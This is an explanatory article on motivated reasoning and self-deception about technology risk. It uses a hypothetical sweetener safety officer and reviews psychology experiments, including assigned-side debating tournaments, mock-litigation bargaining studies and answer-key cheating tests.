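# Motivated reasoning about technology risk: how people come to believe a technology will turn out fine

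## What motivated reasoning is, and how it differs from lying and from honest error

Motivated reasoning is reasoning in which the wish for a certain conclusion affects how a person seeks, weighs or remembers evidence. Francis Bacon described it in 1620, and psychologists have tested it for decades, mostly on beliefs about health, ability and politics. It matters for technology because the people who know most about a product's dangers are often those who build it, sell it or depend on it for their careers. Their reassurances are sometimes right. When one proves wrong, people tend to assume either that they knew all along or that nobody could have known, and overlook the possibility that motivated reasoning misled them.

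Suppose the head of safety at a food company tells a newspaper that the company's sweetener is safe at normal doses. Six years later, doctors trace several hundred cases of liver damage to it. At least five explanations could account for her statement.

- She lied. She had read the company's animal studies, believed that the sweetener damaged livers, and told the newspaper otherwise.
- She was wilfully ignorant, meaning that she chose not to learn something because the answer might be unwelcome. A toxicologist offered her a two-year feeding study and she turned it down, suspecting what it would find.
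- She engaged in motivated reasoning. She read the studies while wanting the product to be safe, and the wish led her to hunt for faults in the bad results that she never looked for in the good ones. She believed what she told the newspaper.
- She made a sincere error, a false belief that she held honestly and that no wish produced. She misread a table of doses, say, and would have misread it just the same for a competitor's sweetener.
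- She judged reasonably and was unlucky. The studies were sound and pointed to safety, and the harm struck only people with a rare enzyme deficiency, too few for any feasible trial to catch.

The sentence in the newspaper is the same in all five cases. One explanation can also turn into another over time. A woman who turns down the feeding study in March may sincerely believe by September that there was nothing to find.

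Motivated reasoning overlaps with rationalization and self-deception. A rationalization is a justification that someone builds for a conclusion they reached, or an act they chose, for other reasons. Self-deception is forming or keeping a false belief because one wants to believe it, despite contrary evidence that one has or could easily get. Motivated reasoning is a process that can lead to self-deception, but it can also reach a true conclusion by luck.

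### How a wish gets to work on a belief

Most later research starts from the psychologist Ziva Kunda's paper *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), which distinguishes two kinds of goal. A person with an accuracy goal wants the right answer, whatever it is. A person with a directional goal wants a particular answer, whether for money or for any other reason, such as the wish to think well of herself. Either goal influences which memories, beliefs and rules of inference she uses. With an accuracy goal she uses the ones she thinks most appropriate, while with a directional goal she uses the ones most likely to lead to the answer she wants.

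The process may begin with a question, as when the head of safety asks herself, "Is our sweetener safe?" People who test a hypothesis tend to look for instances that fit it, even when they have no stake in the matter, so asking whether the sweetener is safe, rather than whether it is harmful, already biases her toward recalling reassuring cases. She then picks rules for judging the evidence, and treats a small sample as a fatal flaw in one study and a detail in another. She may also combine what she has recalled into a new belief, such as a theory of why rat livers are a poor guide to human ones.

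On Kunda's account, people try to build a case for the conclusion they want that would persuade a dispassionate observer. They adopt that conclusion only if they can build the case, and otherwise accept the unwelcome one. Those who succeed have an "illusion of objectivity", a phrase Kunda took from earlier researchers. They do not notice that they consulted only part of what they know, or that they might have justified the opposite conclusion if they had wanted it instead.

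The experiments Kunda reviewed show that motivation can shift what people believe, but only within limits. Experimenters led some students to think that introversion helps academic success, and others to think that extraversion does. Most of the students were extraverts to begin with, and those led to favor introversion rated themselves as less extraverted than the others did, though still as extraverts. In another study, people read that a witness to a hit-and-run accident had identified the car as green, along with figures on how likely any car was to be green. People normally ignore such background figures, but participants who had to answer as the lawyer for the green car company used them.

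In *Real Self-Deception*, the philosopher Mele (1998) singles out Kunda's 1987 study of caffeine as especially persuasive. Kunda gave 75 women and 86 men an article warning that caffeine put women at risk of fibrocystic disease, a breast condition that the article associated, in its advanced stages, with cancer. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the link between caffeine and the disease less convincing than women who consumed little. Among the men, whom the warning did not concern, heavy consumers were if anything slightly more convinced. When the article described only a modest hazard, the difference between the women disappeared. The men's results count against the explanation that heavy coffee drinkers simply have better grounds for thinking coffee harmless, since male coffee drinkers presumably had the same grounds but did not show the same doubt.

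The theory's claim that people search their memories in a biased way has held up less well than the rest. Kunda conceded that her evidence for it was mostly indirect and "by no means ironclad". *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) reports that a meta-analysis of memory studies found only a small average advantage for welcome information, and widely varying results. After all, people need to remember unwelcome facts in order to argue against them. The clearest evidence concerns how people evaluate information once it is in front of them. So the head of safety will probably remember the study with the worst findings very well and have her objections to it ready.

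Hutmacher and colleagues also find that the bias is strongest where information is ambiguous. Information about a new technology is usually ambiguous because the technology has a short record and few accidents.

### "Can I believe this?" and "must I believe this?"

According to the psychologist Thomas Gilovich, people in effect ask "Can I believe this?" about a welcome claim and "Must I believe this?" about an unwelcome one. They can usually answer yes to the first question because almost any claim has some supporting evidence, and no to the second because almost any study has a flaw. Peter Ditto and David Lopez found this pattern in 1992 in an experiment where participants turned over cards with information about a student. As Decision Science News describes it, participants who disliked the student stopped after a few cards, while those who liked him kept looking for something nice to say.

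A stricter demonstration used a logic puzzle. In *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task*, Dawson, Gilovich and Regan had 44 Cornell students fill in a questionnaire that sorted them into people of high or low "emotional lability", roughly how strong and changeable their feelings are. The students then had to test the hypothesis that, in a sample of monks and rabbis, everyone of one type had died early. The researchers picked the type at random, so for about half the students the hypothesis implied their own early death. Each of four cards had a man's lability on one side and whether he died early or late on the other. The visible sides read "low lability", "high lability", "early death" and "late death", and the students had to pick the two cards that would test the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is that low-lability men all died early, the right cards are "low lability"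 and "late death", because only those two could reveal a low-lability man who lived long. Most people overlook the second. Among students the hypothesis threatened, 46% chose correctly, compared with 10% of the others.

The threatened students were reasoning better than the others. This makes motivated reasoning hard to spot from the quality of someone's arguments. Every objection the head of safety raises against the unfavorable study may be correct. Her bias is that she never examined the favorable study as critically. Professional training does not remove this habit. Taber (2006) remarks that scientists, too, accept confirming results more or less at face value and search contrary ones for flaws.

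Thinking harder doesn't reliably help either. Kunda suspected in 1990 that a person with a strong wish and high stakes might just build a better justification, but nobody had tested this properly. Later results are mixed. In the review by Hutmacher and colleagues, some studies find less bias among people with better scientific reasoning skills, while others find that such people use those skills to defend what they already think. Paying people to be accurate reduces the bias to some degree. In older research, telling people to be objective didn't stop them from judging studies that contradicted their views more harshly, but it helped to ask how they would have judged the same study if it had found the opposite.

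### What a person may be unaware of

Writers on the subject often call motivated reasoning unconscious, and the word can refer to three different things.

People may be unaware of their motive. Mele imagines a woman who enrols in law school because she wants her parents' love, but believes she is going only because she wants to be a lawyer. This is perhaps the least common kind of unawareness in companies, since a head of safety, for example, knows that the company pays her.

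She may know that she has a stake and still believe she looked at the data fairly. In Kunda's theory, people are unaware of this kind of bias in their search, and declaring a conflict of interest doesn't make them aware of it.

Or she may believe, somewhere in her mind, that the sweetener is harmful, and avoid thinking about it. People who say of an industry that "deep down they know" are making this claim. It is much the strongest of the three, and it brings her close to lying. A biased search does not imply it, because a search that turns up enough reassurance may leave her with no such belief to avoid.

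### The paradox of self-deception

The idea of a buried belief comes partly from the word "deception". When one person deceives another, the deceiver usually knows the truth and intends the victim to believe something false. If self-deception works the same way, it raises two puzzles. The static puzzle is about her state of mind, since she must believe at the same time that the sweetener is harmful, as the deceiver, and that it is not, as the victim. The dynamic puzzle is about the process, since she must carry out a plan to fool herself, and the plan should fail because she knows about it.

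Some philosophers model self-deception on ordinary deceit by dividing the person into a deceiver and a deceived, either over time or within the mind. In an example of the first kind from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006), an official destroys the records of his illegal conduct and plants false diary entries, counting on his bad memory. A year later, he reads the entries and believes he is innocent. Donald Davidson, among others, instead puts a boundary inside the mind between the attitudes that deceive and those that are deceived. Cases like the official's are possible but rare, and dividing the mind requires assumptions about how it works that few people would accept for any other purpose.

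Mele's answer is to drop the comparison. He gives four conditions that together suffice for a person to deceive herself in acquiring a belief:

1. The belief is false.
2. She treats the relevant evidence in a way that her motives bias.
3. That biased treatment causes the belief, and not by some freak route.
4. The evidence she has at the time supports the opposite better.

She need not ever have believed the truth or intended to fool herself. A desire can make some facts more vivid than others and suggest which hypothesis to test first, and ordinary habits of thought can then lead her to the belief. Mele describes four ways this happens, all of which could occur at the sweetener company. She may dismiss a bad result that she would otherwise have recognised as bad. She may interpret it as good news, for example by taking a run of complaints as a sign of the product's popularity. Her attention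 may drift whenever the topic comes up. Or she may gather evidence selectively, finding an obscure favourable paper and missing the well-known unfavourable one. Selective gathering can leave her with evidence that really does favour safety, which is why Mele treats his fourth condition as sufficient together with the others but not as necessary.

Critics reply that this leaves out the strain in real cases. A student who says she is doing well in biology, but refuses to look at her marks and hurries away from her teacher, seems to know something. Mele replies that a suspicion is enough to explain the hurrying, since she can think there is a fair chance she is failing and still believe she will pass. Richard Holton objected that a person might ignore data and freely admit that she does so because they threaten a belief she cherishes. He would call her wilfully ignorant rather than self-deceived,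 because she is under no illusion about herself. To meet this objection, Mele later added the condition that a self-deceived person must wrongly regard her reasoning as properly directed.

A third complaint is that people want many things to be true without coming to believe them. Mele explains the difference by how much a mistake would hurt the person. A man who loves a certain chocolate will demand a lot of evidence before he believes that exploited farmers produce it. If he took a job campaigning for fair trade, where missing the exploitation would ruin his credibility, he would become alert to the same evidence even though he liked the chocolate as much as ever. The same explanation covers self-deception into unwelcome beliefs, which philosophers call "twisted" self-deception. A jealous husband who dreads being made a fool of may believe on thin evidence that his wife is unfaithful. Motivated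 reasoning can therefore produce warnings as well as reassurance. For example, a safety officer who would lose her job over a missed hazard but only be teased over a false alarm has a motive to see hazards.

Mele seems to be right that ordinary self-deception does not require contradictory beliefs. Psychologists have claimed to find pairs of such beliefs in the laboratory, but he disputes their reading of the experiments. Applying his account does require a fair estimate of what the evidence supported at the time, which can be hard to get. Echarte, Bernacer and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Deception in Terminal Patients*, cite a study in which nearly 70% of patients with advanced cancer thought that chemotherapy was likely to cure them. They attribute much of this to self-deception, but concede that some of it may reflect doctors who did not make themselves clear. A patient who was never told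 the bad news in words she could follow has made an honest error.

### Trivers's hypothesis

The biologist Robert Trivers argued in 1985 that self-deception evolved because it helps people deceive others. A conscious liar gives herself away with shifty eyes, sweaty palms or a croaky voice, while someone who believes her own story shows none of these signs. In later work with William von Hippel, Trivers added that the believer also avoids the mental effort of lying, and that other people punish her less if the truth comes out. If this is right, much self-deception is strategic, meaning that it benefits the believer, for example by making her more persuasive, whether or not she planned it.

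The main rival view is that self-deception protects people from distress. Kevin Simler and Robin Hanson side with Trivers in their book *The Elephant in the Brain*, though Zhang (2021), in *Book Review*, complains that they choose evidence to suit the argument. Trivers himself assumed that the self-deceiver unconsciously keeps a true belief. Mele points out that the hypothesis works better without this assumption, because the unconscious belief might itself produce telltale signs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists further objections. People are poor at detecting lies, so a liar may gain little by believing her own. Simply disregarding the truth would persuade others just as well and leave the speaker with an accurate picture of the world. And often the self-deceiver is the only person deceived. The hypothesis predicts that a motive to persuade should shift what people privately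 believe, and experimenters have tested this.

### Telling the explanations apart

Motivated reasoning is easy to allege but hard to prove, because people's wishes usually agree with their prior beliefs. Scurich and Shniderman (2014), in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, gave 150 Americans a newspaper report of an invented brain-scan study, which was randomly assigned to find either that the death penalty deters crime or that it does not. Supporters of the death penalty thought the science good when it found deterrence and poor when it didn't, and opponents did the reverse. Scurich and Shniderman call this motivated reasoning. But someone who already has grounds for thinking that executions deter crime also has grounds for doubting a study that finds otherwise, whatever she wants to be true. The experiment could not separate the effect of wishes from that of prior beliefs,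 because it randomly assigned only the study's finding. A 2024 experiment by Celniker and Ditto measured people's beliefs about policies separately from their support for them, and found that both contributed to the bias.

In Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, the legal scholar Dan Kahan warns against the circular argument of claiming that someone believes something because it is useful to her, then citing its usefulness as the evidence. An interest in the outcome shows that she had a motive, but not that the motive affected her belief. How much a listener should discount what an interested speaker says is a separate question.

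Researchers can test whether a motive affects belief by assigning the motive at random. In a 1989 experiment by Klein and Kunda, students watched a man get a perfect score in a history quiz, expecting to have him as either their partner or their opponent in a later game. Future partners rated his ability higher, while future opponents thought that luck played a larger part and that the average student would also do well. The two groups had seen the same performance and had no reason to differ beforehand, so what they wanted to be true must have made the difference. Experimenters can also test whether people are aware of their bias, for instance by checking whether they still hold a flattering belief when an accurate answer would earn them money.

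Safety managers aren't randomly assigned to companies, so historical cases require other kinds of evidence. Private records are the best way to catch a lie, provided they show what the speaker herself thought at the time. A colleague's memo proves only that the colleague knew. Observers can also infer what people believe from what they do with their own money, health or career, which is called revealed belief. If the head of safety put the sweetener in her own children's food, she probably was not lying. She could still have been fooling herself, since a self-deceived person would do the same as an honestly mistaken one.

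A change of mind is most informative about why someone held a belief when only one thing has changed. If her confidence in the sweetener collapses the month after she leaves the company, and no new study has appeared, her belief probably depended on the job. If she gives up the belief while still employed, even though doing so hurts her, the evidence has outweighed her wish to believe. In practice, people often change jobs and read new studies in the same year, which makes the cause harder to identify.

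## Debaters assigned a side by lot: whether a motive changes belief

Suppose a survey finds that engineers at a nuclear power station think reactors are safer than people living nearby do. The engineers' salaries may have influenced them, but they also know more about reactors, and people who thought reactors dangerous would probably have chosen other work. Any of these could explain the result on its own. Interviewing more engineers wouldn't show which one does, because pay, knowledge and choice of career go together in almost everyone at the plant.

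Random assignment separates the effect of a motive from that of prior belief, as it did in Klein and Kunda's history quiz, but the students in that experiment had little at stake. Researchers can't randomly choose who runs a reactor. Debating tournaments, however, randomly assign skilled and ambitious people a side to argue 15 minutes before they start speaking.

### Four debating tournaments

In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) used debating tournaments that assign sides by lot to test whether people shift their own beliefs toward a position they have to defend. They surveyed debaters at tournaments in Munich and Rotterdam in 2019 and at two online tournaments during the pandemic, hosted by Amsterdam and the London School of Economics. The 473 debaters came from 58 countries and completed 4,854 surveys on 19 motions. The average debater was about 21 and had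 more than two years' experience.

One motion regretted the European Union's introduction of free movement, and another held that states should aggressively fund geoengineering. Two teams of two argue for each motion (the proposition) and two argue against it (the opposition). The debaters learn the motion, prepare for 15 minutes without researching it, and debate for about an hour. They answered questions at the start of the tournament before they knew any motion, again after preparing but before speaking, and again after the debate but before the judges announced the ranking.

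Debaters first gave the probability of a factual statement that would help one side if it were true. For the free-movement motion, one statement was that more than 35% of British respondents to a 2018 poll saw more disadvantages than advantages for the UK in the Schengen Area, Europe's passport-free zone. Debaters also estimated the chance that the proposition would win at least half of the other debates on the same motion. Their own debate didn't count, because a good debater may reasonably expect to win with a weak case. Finally, they divided up to 10 euros between a neutral charity and one that favoured a side, such as a group campaigning for free movement.

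To give debaters a reason to report what they really believed, the researchers paid for accuracy on the two probability questions. They picked one or two answers at random and gave the debater a lottery ticket for each, with this chance of winning:

chance of winning = 1 − (R − r/100)²

Here r is the probability the debater reported, from 0 to 100, and R is 1 if the statement was true and 0 if it was false. Under this rule, she has the best chance of the prize, by her own estimate, if she reports what she believes. If she thinks a statement is 70% likely to be true and reports 70, her chance of the prize is 91% if it is true and 51% if it is false, which averages 79% given her belief. If she reports 90 to favor her side, the chances become 99% and 19%, and the average falls to 75%. The prize in Munich and Rotterdam was 30 euros, so exaggerating would cost her an average of 1.20 euros.

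### What fifteen minutes of preparation did

At the start of the tournament, future proposition and opposition debaters held the same factual beliefs on average. After 15 minutes with a side to defend, their average beliefs differed. The table shows the gap between the two sides, and a positive number means that each leaned toward its own case. A standard deviation measures how widely individual answers spread.

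| Measure | Gap before the debate | The same gap in standard deviations | Gap after the debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in helpful facts | 7.2 percentage points | 0.26 | 5.1 percentage points |
| Confidence in the side's case | 5.9 percentage points | 0.23 | 7.9 percentage points |
| Charity choice (nine steps) | 0.10 of a step | 0.05 | 0.20 of a step |

The two measures of belief moved by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Before the debate, the charity gap was small enough overall to be due to chance, but it was clear at the two tournaments held in person, where staff supervised the survey more closely. After the debate, it was clear at all four.

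These shifts are modest. Schwardmann and colleagues found that they were about 21% of the average in seven similar laboratory studies. That figure includes the weak charity result, and the two belief measures alone would put it closer to 28%. They suspect the laboratory effects are larger because researchers pick topics with plenty of room for self-persuasion and journals prefer large effects.

The assigned side moved debaters' factual beliefs more than their own politics did. Debaters who had to argue for a proposition were 7.2 points more inclined to believe its facts, compared with 4.6 points for those whose left or right leanings matched it. With the charities, politics mattered much more than the assigned side. Most of these debaters leaned left and not every motion divides left from right, so politics would probably matter more among the general public.

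The size of the shift also varied widely by topic. On geoengineering, the gap in factual beliefs was 0.58 standard deviations, more than twice the average. On whether governments should seize empty homes during a housing shortage, it was 0.28 in the opposite direction, with each side leaning toward facts that favored its opponents. Results for a single motion are noisy, but the variation is a reason not to apply the average to any particular technology.

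Among debaters with more than the median number of years in debating, the two sides differed by about 4 points on factual questions, compared with 10 among the rest. Experience made no difference to their confidence in their side's case. At the online tournaments, the researchers asked judges to predict how far apart the two sides would be. The judges expected a gap of 10 points on facts, and it was 8. Their prediction for confidence was within a point of the actual gap. These predictions don't show whether the debaters could tell that their own opinions had moved.

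### Higher stakes and an hour of opposing argument

If debaters had given survey answers they didn't believe just to support their side, a bigger prize should have made them stop. At the online tournaments, the researchers randomly set the prize for each team and round at either 5 or 50 euros. The gap in factual beliefs was 7.5 points with the small prize and 8.1 with the large one. The gap in confidence fell from 9.0 points to about 5, but that drop could have been due to chance.

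The published summary calls the effects "robust" to the tenfold increase, which is a little strong. The estimate for factual beliefs is so imprecise that the larger prize could have removed more than half of the shift without the test detecting it. The scoring rule also penalizes small errors only lightly. Somebody whose report differs by 7 points from what she believes lowers her chance of winning by half a percentage point, worth 25 cents when the prize is 50 euros. The experiment found no clear improvement from money on this scale, but it doesn't show what would happen if a person stood to lose a year's salary by being wrong.

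The result of the hour of debate is more surprising, because everyone heard the other side's best arguments. Debaters also learned some of them. In the online tournaments, the number of opposing arguments they could list rose from 2.8 to 3.5. Yet the two sides' factual beliefs moved only slightly closer together, their confidence moved slightly further apart, and neither change was distinguishable from chance. The study had about a four in five chance of detecting a halving of the factual gap, so it could have missed a narrowing of a third or so. Political disagreement did shrink over the same hour. Many debaters were arguing against their own politics, so the debate didn't reinforce their political views, but everyone spent the hour reinforcing their assigned side. A survey on the second day of the online tournaments found that the effect of the assigned side on factual beliefs was still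 about 80% as large as it had been just after the debates.

### How the case gets built

On average, debaters reported nearly one more argument for their own side than for the other, and about half an argument more when counting only those they considered very strong. The researchers estimate that this lopsided search for arguments accounts for 14% of the shift in factual beliefs, 44% of the shift in confidence and 58% of the shift in charity choices. These percentages are rougher than the main results because the lottery decided which side people argued but not how many arguments they thought of.

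A debater assigned to the proposition has good reason to spend her 15 minutes on her own side, since that is how she wins. Her mistake comes when she later rates the strength of the proposition's case in a survey, because she judges by the arguments she has collected, most of which are in favour. She knows that she looked for only one kind of argument and should discount for that, but she does so too little or not at all. The same could happen to an engineer whose job is to write the safety case for a new product. After six months she may have forty good reasons to think it safe and three to think otherwise, mostly because her employer asked her to look for reasons it was safe.

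Debaters in the tournaments came to believe the side they had to argue, as Trivers's hypothesis predicts. The same result would follow if the belief were only a by-product of searching for arguments and did the debater no good. Evidence that believing helps would favor Trivers's hypothesis, but it is thin. Debaters whose original factual beliefs happened to suit the side they drew got slightly higher marks from the judges, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance, and Schwardmann and colleagues say the result needs confirming.

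### Reading the file before knowing your side

In the 1990s, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and their colleagues studied assigned roles using a Texas lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000 after an accident. Landeo (2014) describes the set-up in *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions*. One student played the plaintiff and another the defendant. Both read the same file of testimony, police reports and maps, and each knew that the other had read it. Before bargaining, each privately stated what a fair settlement would be and guessed how much a real judge, given the same file, had awarded. A guess within $5,000 of the award earned a dollar. They then had 30 minutes to settle, paying $5,000 in legal fees for each five-minute round that ended without agreement. If they failed to settle, the judge's award of $30,560 applied. Every $10,000 in the game was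 worth one real dollar.

On average, plaintiffs in these experiments guessed an award almost twice as high as defendants did, and pairs whose guesses were far apart were more likely to go before the judge instead of settling. This doesn't yet show that biased guesses prevent settlement, because a stubborn person might both overrate her case and bargain badly.

In 1995 the team therefore changed when people learned their role. Some knew it before they read the case file. Others read the file, said what settlement would be fair, and guessed the award before learning their role. The second group's guesses showed no bias toward a role, since nobody in it had one yet. The bargaining results are more informative, because by then everyone had the same facts and the same financial interest in winning, and the only difference was whether they had read the file as a party to the case. Pairs who knew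 their roles when they read the file settled less often and took longer to settle.

The hypothesis behind the design, according to Autor (2006) in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, is that people find it easier to take in information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they have already made. If that is right, it matters a good deal whether people see the evidence before or after they acquire a motive. A toxicologist who reads the animal studies and writes down her opinion before a company hires her would have some protection against bias from the job, which she would lack if she first read them as the company's head of safety.

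It is uncertain how reliable the 1995 result is. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment on computers. They again found fewer settlements when people knew their role first, but the effect was much smaller, and a statistical comparison favoured the hypothesis that timing makes no difference. They still call the replication a success, partly because the way people weighed the legal arguments accounted for the whole drop in settlements. It seems fairer to say that the replication found the bias in judgment again, at about half its original size, but left its effect on settlements in doubt.

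The amount of information in the file probably matters too. In an earlier experiment on wage bargaining, *Egocentric interpretations of fairness* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) found that background information about the dispute made the two sides' views of a fair outcome more self-serving, because each side had more facts to choose from. People often respond to a dispute about a technology by calling for more information, but this could make the parties disagree more if they have something at stake.

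### Getting rid of the bias

Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, tried to remove the bias in 49 pairs of business students whose course grades depended on how well they bargained. After reading the motorcycle file in their roles, students in about half the pairs had to list the weaknesses in their own case. Of these pairs, 4% failed to settle, compared with 35% of the others. The average difference between the plaintiff's and the defendant's guesses at the award was also smaller, at under $5,000 compared with nearly $22,000.

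The instructions may account for part of this effect. Students read in them that plaintiffs usually get less from the judge than they expect and that defendants usually have to pay more, so a student could have adjusted her guess for that reason alone. But when the same researchers had earlier told people about the bias without asking for a list, neither the bias nor the settlement rate changed. Those people expected to see the bias in their opponent but thought they were immune to it.

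Paying people for accuracy and relieving them of the role both did less to reduce the bias than the list of weaknesses. In *Role Induced Bias in Court*, Christoph Engel and Andreas Glöckner had participants act as prosecutor or defence counsel and then predict the court's ruling. Their predictions still leaned toward their old side after they had stopped playing the part, even with substantial money on offer for a correct prediction. If a head of safety leaves the sweetener company and goes on defending the sweetener, she may have had good grounds all along, or she may just still hold the opinions she took on with the job.

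The bias also appears quickly. Spamann (2024) randomly assigned law students to represent one side in a mock Supreme Court case and found that they leaned substantially toward that side after 40 minutes or less. A simple intervention did not remove the bias.

### Could different starting beliefs explain it?

Many findings that look like motivated reasoning can also be explained without a motive. Bayes' rule is the rule of probability for revising a belief in light of new evidence. Two people can follow it perfectly, see the same evidence, and still disagree about how good that evidence is if they disagreed beforehand.

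Suppose the head of safety thinks it 90% likely that the sweetener is safe, while a worried parent thinks it only 10% likely. A toxicology institute that neither has heard of then reports that the sweetener is harmful. Before the report, both thought there was a 50% chance that the institute was competent. Both also assume that a competent institute is always right and an incompetent one answers at random. The head of safety therefore expected a competent institute to report harm with 10% probability and an incompetent one with 50% probability, so she should take the report as evidence of incompetence. By Bayes' rule, her confidence that the institute is competent should fall from 50% to 17%. The parent expected a competent institute to report harm with 90% probability, so the parent's confidence should rise from 50% to 64%.

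The calculation doesn't include what either person wants to be true, though an observer who heard the head of safety criticize the institute and the parent praise it would suspect both of wishful thinking. It is also reasonable to distrust a source whose report seems unlikely, as people do when a thermometer reads 40 degrees in a snowstorm. Under stronger assumptions, their beliefs could even move in opposite directions. If the head of safety thought the institute was probably hostile, and that hostile institutes report the reverse of the truth, the report would make her surer that the sweetener was safe.

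Different prior beliefs could explain the results of the death-penalty study by Scurich and Shniderman, but not the gap between the two sides in the tournaments. The lottery gave both sides the same starting beliefs on average, and the first survey confirmed this.

The economist Michael Thaler tested trust in news in an experiment published in 2024. Participants answered factual questions on political topics with a number they thought the truth was equally likely to be above or below. They then saw a message saying that the truth was above, or below, that number, and judged whether it came from a source that always told the truth or one that never did. Because they had considered both equally likely, they should have learned nothing about the source from the message, whatever they believed beforehand. They still trusted the source more when the message suited their politics. Thaler couldn't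 assign people a party by lot, so the experiment doesn't show what about being a partisan produces the extra trust. But it rules out the explanation in the sweetener example, in which the message surprises one person and is expected by the other.

Ben Tappin and colleagues raised a separate objection in 2019 to experiments that assign people a position to argue. Participants may suppose that the experimenter picked the position because it is sound, and so treat the assignment as evidence. Telling them that the choice was random prevents this but may give away the purpose of the study. Debaters already know that sides are assigned randomly and don't find this unusual. Only 19% of them guessed anything like the researchers' hypothesis, and excluding those who did, did not shrink the effect.

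Even if she has no wish for her side to be right, a debater may fail to allow for her one-sided search simply because people are bad at allowing for evidence they haven't seen. She might make the same mistake about a subject she didn't care about. Schwardmann and colleagues say they can't tell from their data whether this failure is innocent or whether the wish to be on the right side contributes to it. Either way, the motive to win decided which arguments she looked for, and that is enough for motivated reasoning even if every later step was an ordinary mistake. An employee who is paid to argue for her company's product may therefore come to believe in it without ever having wanted it to be safe.

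### What a story does without any motive

People can also form wrong beliefs when they have no stake in the answer and no side to defend. In *Fooling Yourself*, Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues (2026) had 379 participants at the University of Siena judge which of two options was true, over ten rounds of clues. Some participants read about thefts in a small town with two suspects, while others were told about balls drawn from one of two urns. The odds were the same in both versions, and everyone knew them. In the theft story, each round had a 45% chance of a clue pointing to the real culprit, a 30% chance of one pointing to the other suspect, and a 25% chance of one naming neither.

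A clue that names a suspect should multiply the odds against him by 1.5, the ratio of 45 to 30. Someone who starts undecided and hears two such clues should think him 69% likely to be guilty. A clue that names nobody is equally likely whoever did it, so it should change nothing. But people following the story revised their beliefs after 76% of these empty clues, compared with 64% for the white balls that served the same purpose in the urn version. They often went straight back to 50:50, and their later answers suggest that they started again from there. These resets almost disappeared in a third version, which kept the story but replaced each empty clue with a plain message that there was no new information.

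The participants earned money for being right and had no reason to prefer either suspect, yet still had distorted beliefs, so distortion is not by itself evidence of a motive. The two effects differ in direction. Uninformative details in a story make everybody less decided, which would have brought the two sides of a debate closer together. The debaters instead moved apart, each toward the side they had drawn.

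The two effects could still work together. Albertazzi and colleagues point out that someone hiding unwelcome facts could exploit the resets without lying, by surrounding the evidence with true but irrelevant details. Fact-checkers would find nothing to correct. A company that did this would only need to keep the public from concluding that its product was unsafe, without having to convince them that it was safe.

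## Test-takers who saw the answers: whether people know they are fooling themselves

A debater who has talked herself into a position may not notice that her opinion has changed. This is hard to check in debates, because nobody can say exactly what she should believe about free movement after thinking about it for 15 minutes. A better experiment needs a flattering belief and clear evidence against it that the person has certainly seen. Zoë Chance, Michael Norton and colleagues did this by giving people a test with the answers printed at the bottom of the page, then asking them to predict how well they would do on a test without answers.

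### The answer key

*Temporal view of the costs and benefits of self-deception* (2011) reports four experiments. In the first, as Education Week (2011) describes it, 76 people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology took a short test of "math IQ" and marked their own papers, half of which had an answer key. People with the key scored higher on average, so some of them must have used it. Everyone then predicted their score on a 100-question test that had no key, and those who had seen the answers expected to keep doing well. In later versions, 345 students at the University of North Carolina also took the second test. Those who had the key on the first test fell much further short of their predictions than the others did.

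Test-takers who saw the answers might have predicted high scores on the second test only to avoid admitting that they had cheated. In one version of the experiment, the researchers therefore paid people for correct answers on that test and for predicting their score accurately. Those who had seen the answers still predicted scores that were too high, and they earned 20% less than the other students, according to Mind Hacks' *Downsides of being a convincing liar* (2015). Most of them probably believed their predictions.

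Another 36 students, at Harvard, only imagined cheating on the first test, and they expected to do worse on the second. So people understand that a score obtained by cheating is a bad guide to ability, at least when they only imagine cheating.

This looks like self-deception, but it may instead happen because answers often look obvious once people have seen them, whether or not they want to be clever. Someone who reads "What is the only mammal that truly flies?" and sees "bat" further down the page may feel that she would have got it anyway. The researchers assigned the key at random, which shows that the key raised people's predictions, but they didn't vary the wish to be clever, so the experiment can't show whether that wish played a part. The Harvard students don't settle the matter either, because they saw no answers that could have seemed obvious.

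The best evidence for a motive is that people became even more overoptimistic when they received a certificate for their score on the first test. The certificate told them nothing new about their ability, though some may have taken it as a sign that the score counted. In later cheating experiments by other researchers, summarised by the British Psychological Society, cheats were more likely to say they had known the answers all along. Those experiments could not show whether the cheats were lying or believed what they said.

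### How quickly the belief wears off

Chance, Gino and colleagues (2015), in *The slow decay and quick revival of self-deception*, gave people four general-knowledge tests of ten questions each. In the first study, 36 people had an answer key for Test 1 only and 35 never had one. In the second study, 80 people had a key for Tests 1 and 3 and 68 never had one. After each test, everyone saw their real score, then looked over the next test's questions and predicted their score on it. The table shows the tests that nobody had a key for.

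| Test | Key group predicted | Key group scored | Overprediction, key group | Overprediction, people who never had a key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First study, Test 2 | 6.28 | 4.94 | 1.34 | 0.46 |
| First study, Test 3 | 5.72 | 5.06 | 0.66 | 0.29 |
| First study, Test 4 | 5.53 | 5.11 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| Second study, Test 2 | 6.06 | 5.55 | 0.51 | −0.37 |
| Second study, Test 4, after a second key | 5.75 | 5.28 | 0.47 | −0.09 |

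In the first study, the group with the answer key averaged 7.89 on Test 1. They lowered their expectations for Test 2 by about 1.6 questions, when they should have lowered them by almost 3. Most of them apparently knew that the key had helped but underestimated how much, much as the debaters didn't adjust enough for having looked for only one kind of argument.

Chance and colleagues conclude that self-deception survives one disappointing score, disappears after two, and returns with a second chance to cheat. The evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because they tested whether the predictions of the group with the answer key and the control group exceeded each group's own scores, but not whether the two groups differed from each other. The published averages and test statistics allow a rough comparison. On Test 2, the group with the answer key overpredicted its score by 0.88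 of a question more than the control group did in both studies. That difference is just small enough to be due to chance in the first, smaller study, but it is clear in the second, so the basic effect holds up.

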